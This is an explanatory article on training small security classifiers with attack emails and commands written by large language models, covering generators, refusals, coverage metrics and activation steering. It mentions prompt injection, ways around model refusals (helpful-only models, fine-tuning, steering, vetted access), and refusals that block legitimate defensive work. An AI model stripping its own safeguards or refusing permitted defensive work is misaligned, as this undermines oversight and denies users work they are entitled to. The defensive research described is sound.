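# Training Small Attack Detectors on Data Written by Frontier AI Models

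## What the method is and why it is used

Email filters, malware scanners and content-moderation systems commonly rely on classifiers, programs that assign an item, such as a message or a file, one of a few labels fixed in advance. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, but examples of attacks are hard to get. Large language models can now write convincing attacks on request, so some defenders train small classifiers on attacks written by these models.

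Suppose a company's security team notices a kind of fraud it has not seen before, in which emails pose as a supplier's accounts department and announce new bank details. The team has 50 real examples, too few to train a classifier that reliably recognizes other emails of this kind. It gives them to a large model and asks for 20,000 more, varied in tone, length, sender and pretext. It then adds ordinary business email as the harmless class, trains a small classifier on the mixture and installs it on the mail server. The classifier scores each incoming email without using the large model.

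The large model is the generator, and the 50 real emails are its seeds. The 20,000 new emails are synthetic attack data, meaning attack examples that a model wrote or rewrote rather than ones collected from real attackers. The small classifier is a narrow detector, which is a classifier that is trained for one task and takes no other action.

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, carried out the expansion step at almost the same scale. They had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 real emails (phishing, spam and legitimate), which produced 19,800 variants. These came in three lengths and named either well-known or invented organisations, but each kept the intent of its seed. The imagined team would need far more variants per seed, 400 instead of six, and variants that keep their seed's intent would add no type of fraud missing from the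 team's 50 seeds. Toth and colleagues used their dataset to test large models and did not train a small detector on it.

Others do train on such data. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) describes a system that applies known attack techniques to each item in a list of harmful intents, so that the company need not wait for enough real samples to appear. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) pairs a small phishing detector with emails written by OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a chatbot's traffic, are also trained on model-written attacks.

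### Two methods that look similar

A large model can label real data instead of inventing new data. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, built a filter this way for Google's search advertising, to catch advertisements that become offensive next to a particular search query. A large Gemini model, the "teacher", labelled real pairs of query and advertisement. A small "student" model learned from those labels alone and now runs in a system that handles about 100 billion pairs a day. In a live trial, it cut the offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80 percent compared with the previous filter, with the same false alarm rate.

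The two methods are easy to confuse because in both the large model works ahead of time and the small one works live. They differ in where the examples come from. A teacher labels real advertisements, though it may label some wrongly, whereas a generator writes its own examples and can be wrong about what attacks look like. Labelling, however, only works if the collected traffic already contains attacks. To find enough offensive advertisements, Kumar and colleagues had to build a separate search that expanded from known ones to similar ones.

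A large model can also do the detecting itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models (anyone can download, run and alter them) that read a written policy along with the content to judge, then reason about whether the content violates the policy. A conventional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer the rule from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. If the rule changes, developers must retrain a conventional classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard they can edit the written policy instead.

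### Why real attacks are scarce

Attacks make up a tiny part of the traffic that carries them. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) used nearly four years of email from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Those messages, about 370 million in all, included fewer than ten known cases of spearphishing, which is phishing aimed at chosen people. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) used a far larger collection from 1,500 customers of the security firm Barracuda. Fewer than one email in 50,000 was a business email compromise, a fraud in which an outsider impersonates an employee.

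The data are also private. Before the Berkeley laboratory handed over its logs, its staff replaced names and addresses with scrambled codes and withheld the text of the emails. A detector that reads text can learn nothing from such logs. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) describes the same problem with recordings of network traffic, where removing the confidential contents also removes what some detectors need to inspect.

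Someone then has to label which items are attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that even experts struggle to do this for network traffic, and that detection tools contradict one another. Google's human raters lost focus because almost all the advertisements they reviewed were inoffensive. Labels in published collections can also be wrong. Toth and colleagues found that one "phishing" email in an old public dataset was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

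The data a team manages to collect and label soon goes out of date. Toth and colleagues found that most of the widely used email collections date from before 2010. Phishing websites can disappear within hours, so for *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) had to capture each page within minutes of a report, before the host took it down or replaced it with a harmless one. In *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 security papers and found at least one problem of this kind in 32 of them.

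Goldschmidt and Chudá catalogued 89 public datasets of network intrusions and argue that scarcity is now a smaller problem than researchers mostly not knowing which datasets exist, or using them badly. That criticism is fair for familiar attacks, but it does little to help a team facing a fraud that appeared last month, for which no public dataset can exist yet. Most of the 89 datasets also contain traffic that researchers staged in a laboratory, so they too are a substitute for real attacks.

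### What working offline gains and loses

The most obvious advantage of a small detector is speed. Dalton and colleagues give a limit of a few hundred milliseconds for checking a web page before the user sees it, and an advertising auction allows less time. A small classifier easily meets these limits, but a large model that reasons before it answers is often too slow.

The imagined team pays to use the large model only once, to generate 20,000 emails. If it used that model as its live detector and received a million emails a day, it would pay for a million judgements every day. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches its internal reasoning monitor, which works like gpt-oss-safeguard, took up to 16 percent of total computing power. The company keeps this down partly by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only what they flag to the reasoning model. A narrow detector trained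 on synthetic attacks could serve as that first stage.

A narrow detector also takes no action itself. It returns a number, and other software decides what to do with it. In Barracuda's product, for example, a separate step moves the flagged email into a quarantine folder. An attacker who words an email perfectly therefore gains only one wrong label. A language model, by contrast, takes in instructions and data as the same stream of text, so an attacker can put instructions to the model in an email, a technique called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a user tries to make the model break an instruction from its operator. The smaller model scored 0.51 out of 1 for resisting, and the larger scored 0.73. OpenAI ran that test in ordinary chat, for which it does not recommend these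 models, so the scores don't measure how either behaves as a classifier. Much of the detector's advantage also comes from its narrowness rather than from working offline, because a live large model with no tools attached can also do no worse than return a wrong verdict.

In exchange, the team gives up judgement on cases that its data do not contain. Swanda and colleagues state that detectors frequently misclassify attacks absent from their training data. If the fraudsters stop announcing new bank details for a supplier and start asking the payroll office to redirect a salary, a live model with a policy against "requests to move money under a false identity" has a reasonable chance of catching the new emails. The narrow detector will catch them only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

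A large model is not always the better judge, however. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The team has about that many samples, with 20,000 emails, but does not know whether emails written by a generator count as high-quality.

### Counting the false alarms

A narrow detector gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags the item if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Four quantities describe how well this works:

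- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are attacks.
- **The base rate** is the share of attacks in the whole traffic.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together, so either figure means little without the other.

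Take 1,000,000 emails, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. It flags 950 of the 1,000 malicious emails. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 are real: about 9 percent. In general, for recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

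The detector in the table below is the same in every row. Only the base rate changes.

| Share of emails that are attacks | True alarms per million emails | False alarms per million emails | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 9,995 | 5% |
| 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The top row is for a test set that is half attacks, on which this detector looks excellent. The 5 percent and 0.05 percent rows are the ends of the range that Dalton and colleagues chose to bring their benchmarks closer to real conditions. The last row uses the upper limit that Cidon and colleagues observed in real email.

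Security researchers have long known about the base-rate problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and complains that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, but warns that precision is misleading if the test set contains too many attacks.

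A working product needs a very low false-positive rate. At the Berkeley laboratory, a rate of 0.1 percent would have produced 370,000 false alarms in the search for fewer than ten known attacks. Cidon and colleagues aimed for at most one false alarm per million emails and report achieving one in 5.3 million. In the worked example, the team would have to lower the rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000 for 95 percent of its alarms to be real.

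Using a large model as the live detector does not remove the difficulty. Toth and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the subject and body of each of 23,100 emails. It mistook just 33 phishing emails for legitimate ones but flagged 398 legitimate emails as phishing. Its false-positive rate was therefore at least 1.7 percent, which is what it would be if every email in the set had been legitimate.

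The arithmetic also limits how much synthetic attacks can help a detector. They can raise recall, and they can balance a training set in which harmless emails would otherwise far outnumber attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend this balancing for training but not for testing. False alarms come from harmless emails, so another 20,000 fraudulent ones will not by themselves teach the detector not to flag a supplier's genuine change of bank details.

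### What the generator leaves out, and who can find it

How far a detector of this kind can be trusted depends partly on what the generator leaves out. The generator's output depends on the seeds, the request and its own training, and the imagined team has no complete list of real attacks to compare it with. Kanchi and colleagues observe that defenders generally know less about how attacks are distributed than about harmless data. The team can check its harmless examples against its own inboxes, but to check the attacks it has only the 50 emails it already used as seeds.

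A type of fraud that is missing from the training set does no harm until someone sends it, so it also matters whether attackers can find the gap. Criminals write with large language models too, and may well use the same model as the defender or a close relative of it. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, sorts the literature by whether it treats the language model mainly as a source of harm or as a safeguard, but here the model is both. If attackers accept whatever the model writes by default, the defender's synthetic emails may closely resemble theirs, which helps the detector. But attackers who ask for something the defender never thought to request may get an email from the same model that the detector fails to flag.

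## Specifying the attacks and getting a model to write them

The team first has to describe the attacks it wants the generator to write. The description can consist of seed examples to vary, a taxonomy (a branching list of attack types) or rules in ordinary language. The team then needs a generator that will follow the description, and many commercial models refuse requests about attacks. The detector won't be trained on any attack that the description omits or the generator refuses to write.

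### Seeds, taxonomies and rules

The imagined team already has 50 real emails, so using them as seeds is the obvious choice. Real emails contain details that nobody would think to put in a description, such as how the fraudsters word the subject line or how much they apologise for the inconvenience. But examples generated from seeds stay close to them, and a team with no real examples has nothing to vary. That team could write a few seeds by hand, though they would reflect only what it imagines attackers do.

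A taxonomy starts from a broad heading and divides it. The team might divide payment fraud by the person impersonated (a supplier, an executive, a lawyer) and by the action requested (paying into a new account, redirecting a salary). It can do this without having seen an attack. The list of harmful intents in Cisco's system is a simple taxonomy. The main advantage of a taxonomy is that people can check it by reading it. An analyst is much more likely to notice that payroll fraud is missing from a list of twelve headings than from 20,000 emails. However, a heading contains no example wording, so the generator has to rely on what it already knows to make the attacks realistic.

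Rules state which content is forbidden and which is permitted. The team might forbid any message whose sender poses as a supplier and asks for payment into a new account, and permit a supplier's genuine notice of changed account details that includes a request to confirm by phone. Rules also work without real examples, and writing rules for permitted content makes the team think about the harmless emails its detector must not flag. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from paired rules like these. The weakness is that a one-sentence rule can cover hundreds of different attacks without specifying which ones the generator should write.

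None of the three indicates how common each attack is, unless the seeds happen to be a representative sample. They also work well together, so the imagined team could use a taxonomy for breadth, rules for the borderline cases and its 50 emails as a guide to wording.

### How Simula builds data without seeds

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, describe Simula, a system developed at Google that can start from a written description alone. A model that receives the same broad request thousands of times tends to produce clusters of similar examples and to miss the unusual ones. Simula therefore plans the whole set before it writes any of it. For the imagined team's fraud, the steps would run roughly as follows:

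1. A language model reads the description and proposes factors, meaning the ways in which the emails can differ. These might be the person impersonated, the action requested and the pretext. A person or a model accepts or rejects each one.
2. The model expands each factor into a tree. It might divide "person impersonated" into insiders and outsiders, then divide outsiders into suppliers, lawyers and banks. At each branch it makes several attempts at the list, and in a separate call it acts as a critic that adds, removes and merges entries.
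3. The model decides which trees belong together and how much weight each grouping gets, which avoids senseless combinations. Simula then draws entries from those trees, for example a supplier, a new bank account and an audit as the pretext.
4. The model turns each combination into a specific instruction, which Davidson and colleagues call a meta-prompt. It writes several for the same combination and makes a chosen fraction of them more complex.
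5. The generator writes an email from the meta-prompt, and a critic checks it against the requirements. If the email never mentions an audit, Simula discards it or revises it and checks again.
6. If the example carries a label, the critic considers separately whether the label is right and whether it is wrong. Models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so a critic that answers yes both times has not given a usable verdict.

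The taxonomy provides what Davidson and colleagues call global diversity, and the later steps provide variety and quality within each combination. The plan also makes it possible to calculate how many combinations a dataset can cover. If the trees allow 200 combinations, a set of 100 examples can include at most half of them, and a set of 800 can include each one four times. The team's 20,000 emails would allow 100 per combination. With so many examples per combination, meta-prompts that the model writes independently begin to repeat one another, so Simula can have the model write them in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context.

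*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a person may have to write. To get examples of commands that give an attacker remote control of a computer, an analyst wrote brief guidance on length and realism, and a single instruction to organise the malicious techniques by the program involved and the features it uses. Simula built the detailed taxonomies of malicious and harmless commands, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 10,000 examples of each in about 20 minutes.

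How well the data covers real attacks then depends on how closely the model's taxonomy matches them. Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's taxonomies with six that experts had written. For harmful online content, Simula's taxonomy included about 75 percent of the experts' entries, compared with 59 percent when the model wrote a taxonomy in a single attempt. Simula also added many sensible entries of its own, which raised its overall coverage score to 1.61, where 1 would equal the experts' total. Even with those additions, a team that wrote examples for every branch of Simula's taxonomy could still miss about a quarter of the types that the experts listed.

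The 75 percent figure may also overstate how well the method works. A language model judged which entries matched, and the expert taxonomy dates from 2020, so Gemini may have seen it during training. Gemini would not have that advantage with a fraud that first appeared last month. Simula recovered only 46 percent of the entries for classes of animals, even though biologists have documented them thoroughly.

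Davidson and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on Simula's data for several question-answering tasks, including two on cyber threats. Training on the full system's data almost always worked at least as well as training on data from the simpler versions they tried. The simplest version needed up to five times fewer model calls per example, but the small model learned less from its data as the dataset grew. These tasks tested knowledge and reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors.

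Harder examples were better for most tasks, but a set of law examination questions was an exception. Gemini answered only 57 percent of the questions correctly, its critic rejected 61 percent of the generated examples, and adding more examples helped the small model only when they were less complex. A team that asks for sophisticated attacks from a generator that only partly understands them may therefore get worse data than if it had asked for simple ones.

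### Choosing a generator

A good specification is wasted on a model that will not follow it. The usual candidates differ in more than their willingness:

| Generator | Refusals | Quality | Cost | Permission and handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial model | Common for attacks and hard to predict | High when it complies | A fee for each call | Provider's terms apply; seeds leave the company |
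| Helpful-only model inside a laboratory | Few | High | Mainly computing time | Staff access only; the model itself needs guarding |
| Commercial model with vetted access | Many or few, depending on the tier | High | Fees, an application and security checks | Approved defensive work only |
| Open-weight model | Depends on its training | Often below the best commercial models | Hardware and staff time | Licence applies; data can stay in the company |
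| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Few, if the tuning removes them | Can closely match the chosen attack | As above, plus examples for tuning | The altered model also needs guarding |

An ordinary commercial model has two kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes models trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and separate automated monitors that look for suspicious activity. Much phishing aims to steal credentials, so a request for realistic training examples can look much like a request for a real attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

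AI labs can avoid this by using a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Outsiders usually cannot get access to one. For most security teams, the nearest equivalent is a programme that relaxes restrictions for users the provider has vetted.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of such access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general-purpose models, and OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained for security work. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 percent.

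So Blue's removal of the outer filters made little difference for these requests, because the model itself still refused. A team that wants synthetic exploits could pass OpenAI's checks and receive Blue access, yet be barely more able to generate them. The test covers advanced intrusion, though, and the figures for phishing emails could be very different.

Before approving an application, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Approved users accept monitoring and sign legal attestations, and since September 2026 individual accounts have needed a hardware security key. OpenAI prohibits using Daybreak for customer-facing applications, downstream product traffic or third-party access.

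Offline generation fits that last restriction better than live detection would, since only the team's own staff call the model. It is less clear whether the team may sell the finished detector. Users with trusted access are still bound by OpenAI's general terms, so a company with commercial plans would be wise to get a written answer from OpenAI first. The same applies to contracts with Anthropic, Google or any other provider, where the relevant clause is the one on training other models with the output.

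Anthropic was more restrictive at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. A firm with 50 fraudulent emails was unlikely to be one of them, but it also had little need for Mythos Preview, because a model doesn't have to be able to break into a browser to write a false invoice.

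A team can use open-weight models without applying for access, and can keep its seeds in-house, which matters when they are real emails that name suppliers. Some of these models refuse as firmly as commercial ones, but anyone can retrain them or use activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Fine-tuning on real attacks can also bring the output closer to what attackers send, but it requires examples that the team lacked in the first place.

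A model that never refuses can still produce poor data. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a small "uncensored" model, trained to comply with every request, write 100 harmful questions in each of ten categories. They kept 50 per category and had the model answer each one five times, which gave 2,500 responses. OpenAI's moderation model classified only 1,357 (54 percent) as harmful. Human annotators read 400 of those and agreed that all were harmful.

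That check makes the kept responses more trustworthy, but it also means the researchers discard any harmful response that the moderation model misses, along with the harmless ones. A new detector trained on the remaining data gets no examples of what the moderation model missed, which are the cases where a team would most want a new detector.

### What refusals leave out

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues ran into the problem on a small scale in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025). They wanted model-written phishing to test a detector they had trained on older, real emails. They asked the free version of ChatGPT and a copy of Llama 3 running on their own hardware for batches of 15 emails that impersonated well-known American brands. Over several runs, the models wrote about 300 emails. The researchers checked them for realism and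 for whether they followed the instructions, and kept 88, 43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama.

Kulal and colleagues blame the models' guardrails, which they say made the models less likely to write realistic phishing. This is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. The 300 emails include only those the models wrote, and the paper doesn't report how many requests they refused outright. Some of the 212 rejected emails may have been weak because of the guardrails, and others because the model wrote badly or the instructions were poor. Running Llama locally evidently didn't solve the problem either, since the downloaded model has already been trained to refuse some requests.

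Other researchers have had far less trouble. Toth and colleagues obtained every variant they asked for, including variants of phishing emails. Momeni and colleagues got 10,000 malicious commands from a commercial Gemini model, although they were Google staff and may have faced different restrictions from outside customers. Refusals don't rule out synthetic attack data in general, but they occur unevenly.

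Suppose the imagined team requests 2,000 emails for each of ten types of fraud and loses 30 percent of them. If the losses are random, each type keeps about 1,400 emails. The set is smaller but still covers every type, and the team can request more. Suppose instead that the generator refuses 95 percent of requests for the three most harmful types and almost nothing else. The team again ends up with about 14,000 emails, but only 300 of them belong to those three types, which make up about 2 percent of the training set instead of the 30 percent the team specified.

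The second pattern is more likely, because developers train models to refuse according to how harmful a request looks. In OpenAI's test, the extreme case, the general-purpose model declined nearly every advanced request. None of these studies counts refusals for each attack type across a whole taxonomy, so the size of the effect for phishing or toxic text is unknown. But cautious models almost certainly refuse most often to write the attacks that a defender most needs to catch.

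Asking again until each type reaches 2,000 emails only partly makes up for refusals. A model that refuses to write a blunt threat may agree to write a polite reminder, which leaves the team with 2,000 polite reminders in a category meant to include threats. Accidentally saving refusal messages under the label "phishing" also trains the detector to treat apologies as a sign of phishing.

Refusals can also remove harmless examples from the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters sometimes block legitimate defensive work, and a genuine security warning about fake invoices uses much the same words as an attack. If the generator refuses to write such warnings, the detector loses some of its hard negatives (the harmless items that most resemble attacks) and may raise more false alarms.

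A taxonomy makes these losses much easier to find. The team can record refusals by taxonomy entry. Because the model can also write weak examples without refusing, the team can have a person read samples from the entries with the fewest refusals as well as the most. It can then fill the gaps with another generator, through vetted access or by hand. A team that makes a single broad request has no list to check against, and will probably notice only that it received fewer emails than it asked for.

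### Whether the dataset is itself dangerous

A dataset of convincing attacks can itself be misused. A fraudster could steal a folder of 20,000 convincing fraudulent emails and skip the work of getting them written. Davidson and colleagues accept that Simula's fine control could help someone produce harmful content deliberately. The protections they describe are mostly ways for a careful user to audit a dataset for accidental imbalance or prejudice, and such audits would not stop a malicious user.

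How serious this is depends on the attack. Criminals can already run open-weight models, so a stolen set of ordinary phishing emails would probably save them only a few hours. Stolen malware that already works would help them more, because getting it to run is the hard part. The objection is therefore weak for most text but strong for anything that works as a weapon when copied, and it makes little sense to guard both in the same way.

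Some researchers leave out the worst material. Chu and colleagues excluded child sexual abuse material from their ten categories to prevent its misuse. That was clearly right, but a detector built from such a set isn't trained to catch the excluded material, so whoever runs it needs another method for that category.

A less drastic measure is to remove the parts that make an attack work. Kulal and colleagues replaced links, email addresses and phone numbers with standard placeholders before their classifier saw the text. Momeni and colleagues did the same with network addresses and numbers for the simplest classifier they tested. Teams training such detectors can store the data in this stripped form and lose nothing. If a detector inspects links, its developers could use invented addresses that lead nowhere. For malware, a team can often keep measurements of each file instead of a working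 program.

Ordinary security covers most of the rest. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. This advice is for models that take actions, but isolation suits stored attacks just as well. The imagined team could encrypt the set, keep it off the mail server and the shared drive, give access only to the few people who retrain the detector, and log each time someone opens it. Deleting the set after training would be safer still, but when the detector misses an attack, the team will want the emails again to check whether the set included that type.

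## Measuring and widening coverage

Coverage is the share of real attack types that have at least one example in the training set. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another, and a diverse set can still have low coverage. A generator could write 20,000 emails announcing new bank details, no two of them sharing a sentence, and the detector would still have no example of a request to redirect a salary. Ten clumsy emails would have higher coverage if each showed a different type of fraud.

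Most published metrics measure diversity, because a program can calculate it from the emails alone. Measuring coverage also requires knowing which attacks exist.

### A worked example with ten attack types

Suppose fraudsters use ten types of attack. The team gives the generator one broad request, and the generator writes each type with the probability shown below. The chance that a type with probability p appears at least once in n emails is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

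| Type | Probability | Expected number in 1,000 emails | Chance of at least one in 1,000 | Expected number in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 600 | nearly 100% | 12,000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 200 | nearly 100% | 4,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | nearly 100% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 50 | nearly 100% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 30 | nearly 100% | 600 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 15 | nearly 100% | 300 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 4 | 98% | 80 |
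| 8 | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 59% | 18 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The ninth type has a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 emails and a 63 percent chance in 10,000. The team would need about 30,000 emails to be 95 percent sure of getting even one example, which is very little to train on. The tenth type never appears, however many emails the team generates.

A common way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of types, which is the exponential of the entropy:

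effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here the effective number is about 3.3, so the set is roughly as varied as one with 3.3 equally common types. This number reflects fairly well how much the first few types dominate, but it is a poor guide to coverage. If the generator stopped writing the seventh, eighth and ninth types, coverage would fall from nine types to six, but the effective number would only fall from 3.3 to 3.2.

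### What each measure misses

Some of the measures below use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, written cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram diversity | Distinct sequences of n words ÷ all sequences of n words | The same attack in new words; also varies with length |
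| Compression ratio | Size of the text ÷ its size after compression (higher means more repetitive) | The same attack in new words; also varies with length |
| Embedding distance | Average of 1 − cos over all pairs of examples | Rare types, which affect few pairs; types that the embedding places close together |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of examples | Rare types; anything the similarity measure misses |
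| Coverage | Types with at least one example ÷ types in the taxonomy | Types missing from the taxonomy; whether the examples are realistic or numerous enough |

The first two measures compare only wording, which can vary while the meaning hardly changes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. On story-writing prompts, an n-gram measure of variety rose from 0.23 for the base model (before it learned to follow instructions) to 0.80 for one finished version, while average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model wrote much better stories, but their content was much more similar. A team that checked only n-grams would have concluded that variety had improved.

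Embeddings are better at capturing meaning, but they also respond to topic and tone. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Two different frauds written in the same polite business English could easily score as high, so a small embedding distance does not prove that a set contains only one type of attack.

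The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different examples. It is 1 if all the examples are identical and equals the number of examples if no two are similar. In the worked example, if emails of the same type were identical and emails of different types had nothing in common, the eigenvalues would be the shares of the types, and the Vendi score would again be 3.3. With real text, the score depends on the embedding. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and found that the average score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models.

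Only the last measure in the table compares the set with a list of what it should contain, and that list is hard to get. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 models on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America. The best model covered 97 percent of the answers. For open-ended questions, where nobody can list every answer, they used a substitute called diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. The best single model scored only 24 percent on a set of real user questions. About 43 of its 50 answers were distinct, and the score was low mainly because a second model rated their quality poorly.

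Attack types are more like the open-ended questions. The team can measure coverage against its own taxonomy, but a score of 100 percent would mean only that the set contains every attack type the team thought of.

### Why generators repeat themselves

Real models produce distributions as lopsided as the one in the worked example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave a large group of models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

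The usual explanation starts with the final stage of training, when developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to make answers like the chosen one more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in these choices: people systematically prefer familiar text. If two answers are equally good, people choose the more ordinary one slightly more often. Training can then amplify that small preference until the model gives the ordinary answer almost every time. For a request to write a fraudulent email, the ordinary answer might be a courteous note about an overdue invoice.

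Researchers disagree about how much of the repetition this explains. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traces the loss of diversity to preference training and finds that the preceding stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, preserves diversity. But Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers from the four models they tested were already very similar after the imitation stage, and that preference training made them only slightly more so. They argue that the repeated answers come from the original training on large amounts of text and that later stages bring them out.

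Results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that both patterns occur, depending on the training data. One version of Olmo 3, which learned from reasoning written by just two other models, lost 62 percent of its semantic diversity in the imitation stage and another 4 percent in preference training. A second version learned from a broader mixture and lost 38 percent, then 23 percent. The second version was built on top of the first, so the training data may not explain all of the difference between them. Both ended with slightly more than a third of the base model's diversity. Some of that loss was harmless, because the base model's variety included wrong answers.

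The Hivemind results somewhat overstate repetition. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that almost any set of relevant answers looks repetitive against that baseline. Even pairs of answers expressing different ideas scored above 0.8 between 20 and 32 percent of the time. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the repetition is still real.

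Human answers make a better comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.657 between different people's answers to the same prompt, 0.750 between different models' answers and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. The study had only about three people per prompt, but this ordering is plausible.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the answers formed one dominant group and a long tail. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers included a river, but a few mentioned glaciers, candles or calligraphers. This is fairly encouraging for a team generating attacks, because the ninth attack type is like an answer in the tail. The generator can write it but seldom does, and a better request may produce it.

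### Steering the generator, and what it does to diversity

Activation steering gives more direct control over what a model writes than a request does. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (May 2026), Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues tested whether steered text makes good training data for detectors. They chose four kinds of bad answer: hallucination (inventing facts), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), unfaithfulness to a supplied document, and toxicity.

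For each concept they paired 128 bad answers with 128 acceptable ones and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, for all of them. From these they derived a steering vector, v, which points from acceptable answers towards bad ones. While the model wrote, they replaced its activations h at each step with

h + λv

where λ sets the strength of the steering. They compared four ways of finding v. The simplest subtracts the average activations for acceptable answers from the average for bad ones, and a second method rescales that result to a standard length. The third uses the weights of a logistic regression that separates the two groups, and the fourth uses a more elaborate technique called a recursive feature machine. They ran all four on OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, at ten strengths.

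Stronger steering generally made the answers show the intended concept more clearly, but it also made them less coherent and less diverse. Diversity across the whole set, measured by compression, fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, all except sycophancy in the smaller model. Variety within each answer fell much less, so someone who read a handful of steered answers might not notice how repetitive the whole set had become. On a combined score, the smaller model did significantly better than the larger one in 8 of 16 comparisons and worse in 2.

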